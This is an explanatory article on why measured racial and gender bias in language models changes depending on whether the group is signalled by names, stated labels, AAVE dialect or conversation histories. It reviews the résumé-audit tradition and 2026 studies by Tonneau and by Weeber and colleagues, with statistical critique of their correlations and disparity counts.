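# Why measured bias in language models changes with the proxy used for a demographic group

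## How bias is measured through names, labels, dialect and conversation history

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text. People ask these models for medical, legal and career advice, and some employers use them to sort job applications. Here, a model is biased if it gives systematically different answers to people of different demographic groups on questions where the group should make no difference. Research on this bias has dealt mostly with gender and race, usually in English and with American society in mind. Much of it uses a simple experiment called a counterfactual test. The researcher keeps a question fixed, changes only a piece of text that signals who is asking, and compares the model's average answers across groups. Researchers use this comparison to estimate how the model's answer would change if the same person, with the same problem, belonged to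 another group.

A model that works through text cannot see or hear its user, so bias experiments rely on a piece of text to signal the user's demographic group. Researchers call this text a cue, or a proxy. The four common types are first names, labels that state the group outright, dialect, and earlier conversations written by a member of the group.

### One question under four cues

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used all four families of cues on the same questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, a study of 14.8 million prompts. In one question, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The model must answer only yes or no.

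| Cue family | Version for a Black user | Version for a White user |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A memory note before the question gives the user's name as Tyrone | The same note, with a name such as Greg |
| Stated label | The note reads "User is a Black male" | The note reads "User is a White male" |
| Dialect | The complaint itself becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | The question in its original wording |
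| Conversation history | A Black man's earlier chat with a model, about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, comes before the question | A White man's earlier chat comes before the question |

In the dialect row, the Black version is in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and the White version is in Standard American English (SAE). Names, labels and earlier chats come before an unchanged question, whereas changing the dialect rewrites the question itself. Only the absence of AAVE signals that the writer of the SAE version is White. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a White regional dialect would also have signaled region and class.

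They used only questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. Otherwise, a gap between groups might reflect sound advice, for example if a symptom pointed to a disease more common in one group.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models the same pain cases under eight patient identities, combining four races with two sexes. In one condition the case stated the patient's identity, and in another only the patient's name hinted at it. The rest of the text was identical. Because models choose their words partly at random, Young and Matthews also compared each patient with a White male patient on the same case, using the same random seed, the number that sets those random choices.

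### Differences, ratios and the no-cue baseline

A disparity is the gap between a model's average outcomes for two groups on the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, write *p*(B) for the share of "yes" answers that Black-cued users receive and *p*(W) for the share that White-cued users receive. Auditors report the gap in one of two forms:

- difference = *p*(B) − *p*(W)
- ratio = *p*(B) / *p*(W)

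Parity, meaning no disparity, is a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. For a question with a numerical answer, such as what salary to ask for, the comparison uses average amounts instead of shares. Some authors subtract or divide in the opposite order, so a reader has to check which group comes first before comparing two papers. A higher number is not always a better outcome, since more "yes" answers to the weight-loss question mean more visits to the doctor, which the patient may not need.

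Many studies add a no-cue baseline, which is the model's answer to the same question with no demographic signal. Suppose the model answers "yes" to White-cued users 70% of the time and to Black-cued users 66% of the time. If the baseline is 70%, the Black cue lowered the rate, and if it is 66%, the White cue raised it. A dialect test cannot distinguish between these two explanations for the gap, because the same prompt serves as both the White version and the baseline.

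### From résumés to prompts

Economists built this kind of experiment to study human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in 2001 and 2002 to employers who had placed more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés for each advertisement. One stronger and one weaker résumé, chosen at random, carried a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the others carried a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The economists took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which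 many respondents did not identify as Black.

Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned White-sounding names to 2,435 résumés and Black-sounding names to another 2,435. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The difference is 3.20 percentage points, and the ratio of the White rate to the Black rate is 1.50. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

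An audit should also report the underlying rates, because the same gap can be a large or small relative advantage. The gap of 3.20 percentage points was a 50% advantage because callbacks were rare. If employers had called back 70% of the applicants with Black-sounding names, the same gap would have been an advantage of only about 5%.

Bias measurement in language models also began with names. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of the chatbot BlenderBot talk to each other. One copy first introduced itself by name, and Smith and Williams counted any measurable difference in the words that followed as bias. Of the first replies containing the phrase "real name", 96% followed a name associated with Black people. Audits in the economists' sense came soon after. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) applied the résumé method to ChatGPT, partly because a model can rate similar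 candidates one after another without the earlier ones affecting later ratings or revealing the experiment. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) added a counterpart to the Chicago street survey by asking the models to report each applicant's race and gender from the application materials. The models identified the intended groups about as well as human readers do when a researcher changes the name on a résumé.

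The closest copy of the original is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a candidate for a real job posting. Each candidate appeared twice, once with a distinctively Black name and once with a distinctively White one, with everything else the same. That gave 24,024 pairs per model. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. All the other pairs were ties, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Every later model in the panel showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names. The study signalled race only through names, so its results don't show how the same models would have responded to a label or a dialect.

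### Three audits of one invented model

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers questions on which "yes" is the better outcome for the user. Users presented as White get a "yes" 70% of the time regardless of how the prompt signals their race, but the rate for users presented as Black depends on which signal is used.

| Cue | White-cued "yes" | Black-cued "yes" | Difference | Ratio (Black/White) |
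|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 70% | 71% | +1 point | 1.014 |
| Stated label | 70% | 74% | +4 points | 1.057 |
| Dialect | 70% | 66% | −4 points | 0.943 |

Suppose three teams audit this model, each using a single cue and 2,000 answers per group. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on each difference is just under 3 points. The team using names finds a 1-point gap, which is within the margin of error, and reports no detectable racial bias. The team using labels reports that the model favours Black users, and the team using dialect reports that it disadvantages them. All three calculations are correct. The label and dialect results are a sign reversal, meaning that two cues for the same group produce disparities in opposite directions. Pooling the data would not help much, because the average rate for Black-cued users, 70.3% (a ratio of 1.005), hides the fact that two of the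 three cues moved the answers by 4 points.

### Do the cues measure the same thing?

An auditor who tests one cue and then reports a result about Black users assumes that another cue would have given much the same result. In Tonneau and colleagues' terms, the auditor treats cues as interchangeable measures of one underlying behaviour. Few papers state or defend this assumption. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 bias tests for language models and found that only 18% used any proxy beyond identity terms, pronouns and names. For 71% of the tests, it found no reasoning behind the choice of demographic terms.

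*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings social scientists' vocabulary for this problem to the study of fair algorithms. A construct is a theoretical quantity that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers must measure it through something observable, such as income, and that choice is an operationalization. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers capture the construct, which Jacobs and Wallach say is always a matter of degree. In a bias audit, the construct is the model's unequal treatment of a group, and the cue is part of the operationalization.

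One way to test construct validity is to measure the same thing by different methods and see whether the results agree, which is called convergent validity. The classic psychology paper on the idea, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), places reliability and validity on a continuum, where agreement between very similar methods shows reliability and becomes evidence of validity as the methods differ more. If two lists of Black-associated names yield the same disparity, that is therefore weak evidence about Black users in general, because both lists share the prompt format and whatever else such names convey, including social class. Finding the same disparity with a name and with a dialect would be much better evidence.

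Campbell and Fiske regarded every test score as a mixture of the trait being measured and the method used to measure it, and the method often had the larger effect. In a 1934 data set they reprinted, schoolchildren's ratings of their peers' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same peers' honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A researcher who had only the ratings could easily have mistaken them for a sound measure of courtesy.

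In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks nominally on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give false confidence. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement may mean that one measure is faulty, or that each is a reasonable measure of something different. The second explanation is plausible when results from a label and a dialect disagree, because a model may well respond differently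 to the word "Black" than to AAVE grammar.

### Claims about a group and claims about a cue

A single careful dialect experiment can show that a model marks down AAVE. Showing that the model treats Black users worse takes more evidence, because dialect is only one cue to a user's race. Either the disparity has to keep its direction across several families of cue, or the auditor has to know how often Black users actually write in AAVE, mention their race or reveal their names, and weight the results accordingly.

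Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same distinction in a footnote, writing that their effects were, technically, about "the racial soundingness of names". They added that their results did not represent the average African American, who may not have such a distinctive name. Dialect has the same limitation, since not all Black Americans speak AAVE and not everyone who speaks it is Black. In the invented example, a Black user who writes in SAE and gives no other sign of race gets a "yes" 70% of the time, the same as a White user, while anyone who writes in AAVE gets one 66% of the time. The lower rate would harm users who write in AAVE even if the model never inferred anyone's race.

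## Four cues compared on 14.8 million advice prompts

Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues for the same group of users, as in the invented example, but with real models. They released the study in January 2026 and later revised and retitled it. They describe it as the first systematic comparison of its kind that they know of. It covers race (Black and White) and gender (male and female) in an American setting. Only race has a dialect cue, so all four families of cues can be compared only for race.

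### The questions and the models

Tonneau and colleagues took 501 first-person questions from the bias tests in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). The health questions name a symptom and ask whether to seek care. The salary questions describe a job offer and the user's background and ask what starting salary to request. The legal questions describe how someone, such as an employer, has treated the user and ask whether that treatment is illegal. The model must answer the health and legal questions with only "yes" or "no", and the salary questions with a single number.

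The 4,440 health questions combine 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking about care. The 5,000 salary questions draw on 100 job profiles and 66 cities, and the 5,000 legal questions draw on 197 scenarios and 63 cities.

The right answer had to be the same for users of either race and either gender. A doctor checked that the advice sought in the health questions should not depend on the patient's demographics. The salary questions include the job, the type of company, the location, and the user's education and experience, so race and gender should not affect the answer. The legal questions include the city, which determines which laws apply, and cover only situations where the law is the same whoever asks.

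Kearney and colleagues had also picked the health and legal questions on which their own models' answers were least certain. If a model's probability of answering "yes" is close to 1, its answer will be "yes" under any cue, so cue effects are easier to detect on uncertain questions. Results on these questions probably overstate how much a cue matters on everyday ones. Tonneau and colleagues tested different models and reworded many of the questions, so this selection may apply only partly to their study.

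They tested Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B; OLMo2-7B, whose developers have published everything about it; and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off. They ran the first two, which are small models, three times each with different random seeds, and GPT-5.2 once.

### How the cues entered the prompt

The study took names from three published lists, by Rosenman and colleagues, Elder and Hayes, and Tzioumis. For each of four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women), it kept the 50 most strongly associated names from each list. The White men's names on Rosenman and colleagues' list include Colt, Patryk and Yitzchok, so some of the "White" names also suggest a Polish or an Orthodox Jewish family. Elder and Hayes's White names are plainer, such as Greg and Todd. Their Black names include Jerome and Maurice, which Bertrand and Mullainathan had dropped as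 too ambiguous.

The stated labels came in 23 wordings, from "User is Black" to longer forms that add gender and nationality. Eleven give the user's race as Black, eight give it as White, and four mention only gender or nationality. For dialect, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano translated every question into AAVE as literally as possible, and a native speaker reviewed the translations.

The conversation histories came from two collections, PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, in which participants chatted with language models and reported their own demographics. Tonneau and colleagues kept only American participants and formed 50 clusters per collection, each with one conversation from every one of the four groups. Many participants in the Community Alignment Dataset started with the same prompt, so the conversations in a cluster could share a topic. PRISM has no shared opening prompts,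 and its topics can differ between groups.

The study put every name and every conversation history before every question, so these two cues make up almost 98% of the 14.8 million prompts. Dialect accounts for only 14,440 prompts, one AAVE version of each question, so the total indicates little about how precisely the study measured dialect.

### Do two cues move the same answers?

Tonneau and colleagues first looked at users of one race and asked whether different cues change the model's answers in the same way. For each question *q*, they computed a shift from the no-cue baseline:

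shift(*q*, cue) = average answer to *q* with the cue − average answer to *q* without it

They then correlated the shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in exact proportion, and 0 means that their shifts have no linear relation.

Two name lists produced shifts that correlated at about 0.99, although the lists share few names, and the shifts from the two history collections correlated at 0.92. Names and labels correlated at 0.84, histories and the other cue types at about 0.7, and AAVE and everything else at only 0.49. By this measure, the type of cue mattered more than the race it signaled, since shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue type was held fixed, while shifts for the same race under different cue types correlated at 0.66.

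These correlations may overstate how much the cues agree, because every shift for a question is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answer. The models' answers are partly random, and each run has only one no-cue answer per question. If that answer is an unusual "no", the shift for that question looks large under every cue.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much. Suppose that no cue had any effect, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of answers per question under two cues for every no-cue answer. If all answers are equally noisy, the shifts would still correlate at

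*r* = 1 / √((1 + 1/*n*₁)(1 + 1/*n*₂))

Each name list has 100 Black names, so *n* is 100 for each list. It is 11 for the Black labels, 8 for the White labels and 1 for AAVE.

| Comparison | Reported correlation | Expected if no cue had any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two name lists, same race | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two history collections, same race | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Names and labels, same race | 0.84 | about 0.95 |
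| AAVE and other cues | 0.49 | about 0.70 |
| Black and White names | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black and White labels | 0.89 | 0.90 |

We would therefore see near-perfect agreement between name lists even if the models ignored names. The same goes for the almost identical shifts for Black and White users under one cue. Tonneau and colleagues checked that the shifts vary from question to question, with a standard deviation of at least 0.14 on the yes-or-no questions, and that two other measures of similarity give the same pattern. But random error in the baseline would also produce that variation, and it would affect all three measures.

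The paper's central claim holds up better. AAVE, labels and histories agree with other cues less than shared error alone would predict, so these cues must have changed the answers in different ways or by different amounts. However, the figure for AAVE is low partly because each question has only one AAVE version, compared with a hundred versions for names.

### Disparities that change direction

The gap between groups matters more to an auditor, and it does not depend on a shared baseline except in the dialect condition. Tonneau and colleagues computed the Black/White ratio for each cue in nine cells, one for each combination of model and question type, and did the same for women and men. Most cells have eight cue versions for race and seven for gender, counting each name list and each history collection separately.

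| Questions | Model | Black/White ratio, lowest to highest cue | Cues against the majority | Female/male ratio, lowest to highest cue | Cues against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993–1.077 | 5 of 8 | 0.985–1.001 | 1 of 7 |
| Health | LLaMA-3.1 | 0.983–1.025 | 1 of 8 | 0.977–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Health | OLMo2 | 1.001–1.075 | 0 of 8 | 0.994–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959–1.024 | 3 of 7 | 0.989–1.019 | 1 of 6 |
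| Legal | LLaMA-3.1 | 0.950–1.000 | 1 of 8 | 0.990–1.032 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | OLMo2 | 0.984–1.063 | 5 of 8 | 1.003–1.046 | 0 of 7 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999–1.018 | 3 of 8 | 0.999–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | LLaMA-3.1 | 0.994–1.015 | 1 of 8 | 0.976–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | OLMo2 | 0.920–1.006 | 4 of 8 | 0.976–1.004 | 2 of 7 |

A sign reversal counted only when the two cues' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Eight of the nine cells contain a reversal for race, and eight contain one for gender. The exceptions are OLMo2's health answers for race and its legal answers for gender.

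They also judged whether each cue favoured Black users, favoured White users or showed parity, and compared each verdict with the most common one in its cell. For race, 23 of 71 verdicts (32.4%) differed from the most common one, and for gender, 14 of 62 (22.6%) did. In two of the race cells, only three of the eight cues supported the most common verdict.

GPT-5.2's legal answers illustrate this in a single cell. In one question, a user in Hanover, New Hampshire, works more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay and asks whether the employer is breaking the law. A "yes" supports the user's case. Each cue's ratio covers all 5,000 legal questions.

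GPT-5.2 answers "yes" to about a third of these questions. If White-cued users get a "yes" 33% of the time, Black-cued users get one 31.6% of the time with the lowest-ratio cue (0.959) and 33.8% with the highest (1.024). A team using the first cue would report that Black users get 14 fewer "yes" answers per thousand questions, while a team using the second would report that they get 8 more. A team that picked one of the seven cues at random would have a three-in-seven chance of reaching a different verdict from the most common one.

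### Which reversals matter

Most of the ratios lie within a few percent of parity, and the rule for counting reversals does not require both cues to be clearly away from it. LLaMA-3.1's legal answers count as a reversal although the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so the cues there range from practically no gap to a 5% disadvantage for Black users. Non-overlapping intervals are a demanding test of any one pair of cues, but eight cues make 28 pairs, and only one pair has to pass for the rule to count a reversal.

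A stricter rule would require ratios at least 1% away from parity on both sides. Three of the nine race cells (LLaMA-3.1 on health questions, and GPT-5.2 and OLMo2 on legal questions) and two of the gender cells meet it. At 2%, the only cell that still qualifies is the race cell for GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

The cues' disagreement about the size of the gap seems more serious than their disagreement about its direction. Depending on the cue, the ratio for OLMo2's salary advice ranges from 0.920 to 1.006. The upper end is close to parity, but at the lower end the model advises a Black user to ask for 8% less, or $7,200 less on a salary of $90,000. An auditor who used only the cue that produced the 1.006 ratio would miss that gap.

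A ratio near 1 can also hide a large relative gap in the less common answer. GPT-5.2 answers "yes" to most of the health questions. If White-cued users get a "yes" 80% of the time, a ratio of 1.077 means Black-cued users get one 86% of the time. Then 20% of White-cued users and 14% of Black-cued users are told they need no care, a ratio of about 0.7.

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the smaller gaps. Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on 150 questions of each type under each cue. The average answer varied 5 to 18 times as much between cues as between runs. But this comparison is about the overall level of the answers, which changes a lot with the cue. The share of "yes" answers on legal questions ranged from 27% to 38% across cues, and the racial gaps are much smaller than that difference.

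For the legal questions, the largest standard deviation between runs was 2.1 percentage points. With 5,000 questions instead of 150, that would shrink to about 0.4 points for one average and 0.5 points for the gap between two. A gap of 1.4 points, as in the legal example, would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a gap of half a point could easily do so. OLMo2's results are noisier than you would expect from the amount of data. Its Black/White ratio, averaged over tasks and cues, had a standard deviation of 0.015 across the three seeds, which is as large as many of the disparities in the table.

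### What the confidence intervals leave out

The verdicts and reversals all depend on confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the ratio for each. The width of the intervals depends on whether the bootstrap samples single answers, whole questions, names or conversations, and Tonneau and colleagues do not state which they used.

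The choice can change the result. In the history condition, each collection supplies 100 conversations by Black users and 100 by White users, and each conversation precedes all 5,000 legal questions. That gives 500,000 answers per race in a single run. Drawing single answers would treat them all as independent and put the margin of error on the gap at about 0.2 percentage points. But answers that follow the same conversation tend to be correlated. If the share of "yes" answers varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin would be about 2.8 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

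Ten points is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) placed conversations from the same two collections before 50 questions from each of five areas. Depending on the conversation, answers differed by up to 50 percentage points, or by up to $20,000 for salaries. The gaps between demographic groups were far smaller. Statistically significant salary gaps averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, and on yes-or-no questions the most distinct groups received different answers to at most two questions in 50.

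Kearney and colleagues partly addressed this problem with mixed models, which are regressions that can give each question its own baseline. When they analysed one question at a time, they also gave each user a baseline. They found significant racial gaps in the salaries that models recommended after a conversation, but the largest was just over $400. Tonneau and colleagues found near parity with history cues. These results are closer than they sound, because a $400 gap in a professional salary puts the ratio within about half a percent of 1.

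### Comparing the disagreement with coin flips

A disagreement rate of 32.4% is hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance. Tonneau and colleagues don't give one, so the rough estimates here assume that each cue's direction is a fair coin toss. With eight cues, an average of 2.9 would fall on the minority side. The expected disagreement is about 36% over all 71 verdicts for race and about 34% over the 62 for gender.

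On race, then, the cues agreed on a direction hardly more often than coins would. On gender, at 22.6%, they agreed more often.

The benchmark is loose because the cues are not independent. If the three name lists always agreed, and the two history collections did too, coin flips would produce only about 30% disagreement in a cell with eight cues. The verdicts also have three possible values, and if all three were equally likely, the expected rate would be about 49%. The observed rate for race falls between these figures. This is consistent with a model that responds differently to each cue, but also with a model that has almost no racial disparity and whose tiny gaps fall on either side of parity more or less by chance. The size of the ratios better distinguishes these two explanations. It suggests real differences between cues in some cells (OLMo2 on salaries, GPT-5.2 on health) and very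 little difference in others.

### How often the models recognize the cue

Cues might give different results simply because the model recognizes some and misses others. To measure cue strength, Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the same prompts and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown, guessing even when the signal was weak. The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts that each model classified as Black.

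| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names, Rosenman and colleagues | 11.2% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Names, Elder and Hayes | 4.7% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Names, Tzioumis | 4.7% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| History, Community Alignment Dataset | 0.13% | 0.0% | 0.20% |
| History, PRISM | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.23% |

Only the stated labels worked reliably, though they failed a third of the time with OLMo2. GPT-5.2 identified three to four times as many users from Rosenman and colleagues' names as from the other two lists. Those two lists may produce a ratio near 1, but it would be weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 treats users it takes to be Black.

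Conversation histories carried almost no signal about race, and using a stronger model does not seem to fix this. Neplenbroek and colleagues used Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to predict the ethnicity of PRISM users from their conversations. It scored 68.4 out of 100, while always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2.

Asking a model to guess a writer's demographic group does not directly show what affects its advice, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge. OLMo2 never classified a writer of AAVE as Black, but its answers to the AAVE questions changed with the questions' reading level.

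### The missing White dialect

The dialect condition uses the unmarked question in SAE instead of a matched White cue, because Tonneau and colleagues thought that any White dialect would also signal region and class. Their classification data give some support for this substitution with LLaMA-3.1, which classifies almost every user as White unless the prompt states otherwise, but none with GPT-5.2, which tends to answer "Unknown".

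The regressions in their appendix give a reason to doubt the substitution even for LLaMA-3.1. With reading level held constant, LLaMA-3.1 answered "yes" to unmarked health questions 2.1 percentage points more often than to White-cued ones, and to unmarked legal questions 3.5 points more often. OLMo2 answered "yes" to unmarked questions 2.6 points less often on health and 6.5 points more often on legal matters. The differences between Black-cued and White-cued users were 1.5 points or less. Both small models therefore answered unmarked and White-cued users noticeably differently, so a ratio that uses one as its reference group is not strictly comparable with a ratio that uses the other.

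The comparison also mixes the effect of AAVE with the effect of rewording, because GPT-5 nano reworded every AAVE question and left the SAE questions unchanged. Having the same model paraphrase the questions in SAE would separate the two effects.

Some of the reversals do not depend on this comparison. None of the nine gender cells has a dialect cue, but eight still contain a small reversal.

### Inferred race, cued race and reading level

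Tonneau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences between cues with regressions. They predicted each answer from the race the model inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the prompt's Flesch–Kincaid grade, a measure of reading difficulty based on word and sentence length. They compared only prompts built on the same question. The coefficients below are in percentage points of "yes" answers for health and legal questions and in dollars for salaries.

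| Model | Questions | Inferred Black rather than White | Cued Black rather than White | One grade harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | Health | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo2 | Health | −0.8 | +0.03 | +0.4 |
| OLMo2 | Legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| OLMo2 | Salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | Health | 0.0 (not significant) | +1.3 | +0.5 |
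| GPT-5.2 | Legal | −0.4 (not significant) | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

From these results they conclude that answers follow the race the model infers more closely than the race in the cue. That conclusion fits the two small models well, but for GPT-5.2 it holds only on salaries. The GPT-5.2 salary effect is no longer statistically significant in a further analysis that controls for length, vocabulary, grammar, sentiment and politeness. In that analysis, inferred race remains significant in four of the nine cells, all of them from the small models.

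For LLaMA-3.1, the regressions explain 4.5% of the variation in health answers, 4.8% in legal answers and 0.1% in salaries. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because a single "yes" or "no" from a model that answers partly at random is hard to predict. Neplenbroek and colleagues removed much of that randomness by averaging the answers to 50 questions after each conversation. Their regression explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment Dataset, mostly through the topic of the earlier conversation. Salaries were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after those about job hunting. The 77.5% figure measures something different from the earlier percentages, but it suggests that reading level leaves out much of the information a conversation history adds to the prompt.

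The coefficients don't establish causation, because the models' guesses weren't randomly assigned, and whatever in a prompt leads a model to guess "Black" may also change its advice directly. The type of cue explains 45% of the variation in reading level. A conversation history raises the reading level by about five grades and makes the prompt several times longer, while AAVE lowers the reading level by about two thirds of a grade. The regressions have no separate term for the type of cue, so the reading-level coefficient may reflect anything else that histories add.

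In the regressions on dialect alone, LLaMA-3.1 recommended salaries $11,057 lower on AAVE questions when it had classified the user as Black than when it had classified the user as White. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $6,214 higher for users it had classified as Black. Each question has only one AAVE version, so these regressions compare users who are asking about different jobs. If LLaMA-3.1 classifies users as Black more often when the job is badly paid, much of its $11,057 gap could come from differences in pay between the jobs.

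### What they recommend

Tonneau and colleagues recommend that auditors use cues that real users produce, test several cues, and control for other differences that accompany each cue. The table of ratios justifies testing several cues even without the regressions.

Tonneau and colleagues' advice about realism is harder to follow, and their own cues vary in how realistic they are. A chat service may well store a user's first name. The conversation histories are real, though participants held the conversations for research. A model produced the AAVE questions by literally translating sentences that someone else wrote. Tonneau and colleagues note that researchers still know little about which cues people give when they use these systems, or how often.

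A more realistic test can also be less controlled. Black and White users may choose different topics, and matching conversations on topic, as the Community Alignment Dataset partly allows, removes that difference from the test. Matching makes it easier to tell whether a model responds to race itself, but unmatched conversations are closer to the advice the two groups would actually receive. An auditor has to decide which of these to measure before choosing the cue.

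## Six ways of introducing the same user: high correlations, different disparities

A chat service can store a user's name or background and include it in the system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user's first message and that usually comes from the company running the service. Users can also mention these details in their own messages, called user prompts. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of such a cue matters, as well as its type.

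The study used six cues, none of them based on dialect. Four gave the user's name or stated the user's group, in either the system prompt (for example, "The user is Black") or the user prompt ("I am Black"). The other two used conversation histories, which were either from human participants in PRISM or written by a language model.

The cues signalled ten personas: three genders (female, male and non-binary), four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over). For each persona, Weeber and colleagues used five names, five wordings of the label and five conversations of each kind. The names came from North Carolina's voter register, with unisex names used for non-binary users. When they compared groups on one attribute, such as race, they matched the names and conversations on the other two.

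The 1,666 questions came from four collections:

- 500 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The score is how often the model agrees with the forum's verdict.
- 500 medical claims, which the model has to call true or false.
- 500 of Kearney and colleagues' questions, covering medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries. Weeber and colleagues treated these five areas as separate tasks, which makes eight tasks in all.
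- 166 requests to write about a political issue. Another model rated each text from 1 (entirely favourable) to 5 (entirely unfavourable).

They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model answered every question three times for every version of every cue. With a no-cue baseline, that came to 10.5 million responses.

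### Correlations between cues

Across the whole study, answers under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Answers from any two models correlated at only 0.68 to 0.88, so changing the model altered the answers more than changing the cue. Correlations between cues were lowest for the medical claims (0.73 to 0.90) and highest for the salary questions (all above 0.98). Weeber and colleagues conclude that the cues have little impact on the salary answers.

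The salary figures in the paper's appendix don't support that conclusion. With a stated label in the user prompt, the models advised users aged 55 and over to ask for $7,849 more than users aged 18 to 34. With a name in the same position, the gap was $58.

These results are compatible because a correlation across questions mostly reflects how much the questions differ from one another. Suppose that the share of "yes" answers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. Under one cue, Black-cued users score 1 point above each question's average and White-cued users 1 point below, a gap of +2. Under another cue the positions are swapped, and the gap is −2. If *σ* is the standard deviation between questions and *d* is half the gap, the correlation between the two sets of answers is

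*r* = (*σ*² − *d*²) / (*σ*² + *d*²) = (900 − 1) / (900 + 1) ≈ 0.998

The two cues support opposite conclusions about bias, but the answers they produce are almost perfectly correlated. Even with gaps of +10 and −10 points, the correlation would still be 0.946, which is within the range Weeber and colleagues found.

The salary result follows the same pattern. If recommended salaries vary between jobs with a standard deviation of $25,000, those recommended under a cue with a $7,849 age gap and under a cue with no age gap would still correlate at about 0.988. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the same problem with human raters, where two raters' scores can correlate at close to 1 even when the raters agree poorly.

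A low correlation is also poor evidence that disparities differ. If a cue changes the answers to some questions in the same way for every group, the correlation falls but the gap between groups stays the same. The medical claims task had the lowest correlations in the study, but no gap between groups on that task exceeded 1.5 points under any cue.

Tonneau and colleagues correlated shifts from the no-cue baseline, which removes the differences between questions. But a correlation of shifts still does not estimate the gap between groups. To find out whether two cues give the same disparity, an auditor has to calculate the disparity under each cue and compare the two.

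### Disparities under each cue

Eight tasks and three attributes (gender, race and age) give 24 combinations in which a cue could produce a disparity. For each one, Weeber and colleagues tested whether the groups' averages differed at the 1% significance level, and then which pairs of groups differed.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant disparity, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Label in the user prompt | 20 |
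| Label in the system prompt | at least 10 |
| Human conversation history | 9 |
| Synthetic conversation history | at least 4 |
| Name in the user prompt | at least 4 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |

Weeber and colleagues report three of these counts in their text. The "at least" figures come from counting the combinations in their appendix with at least one significant pair.

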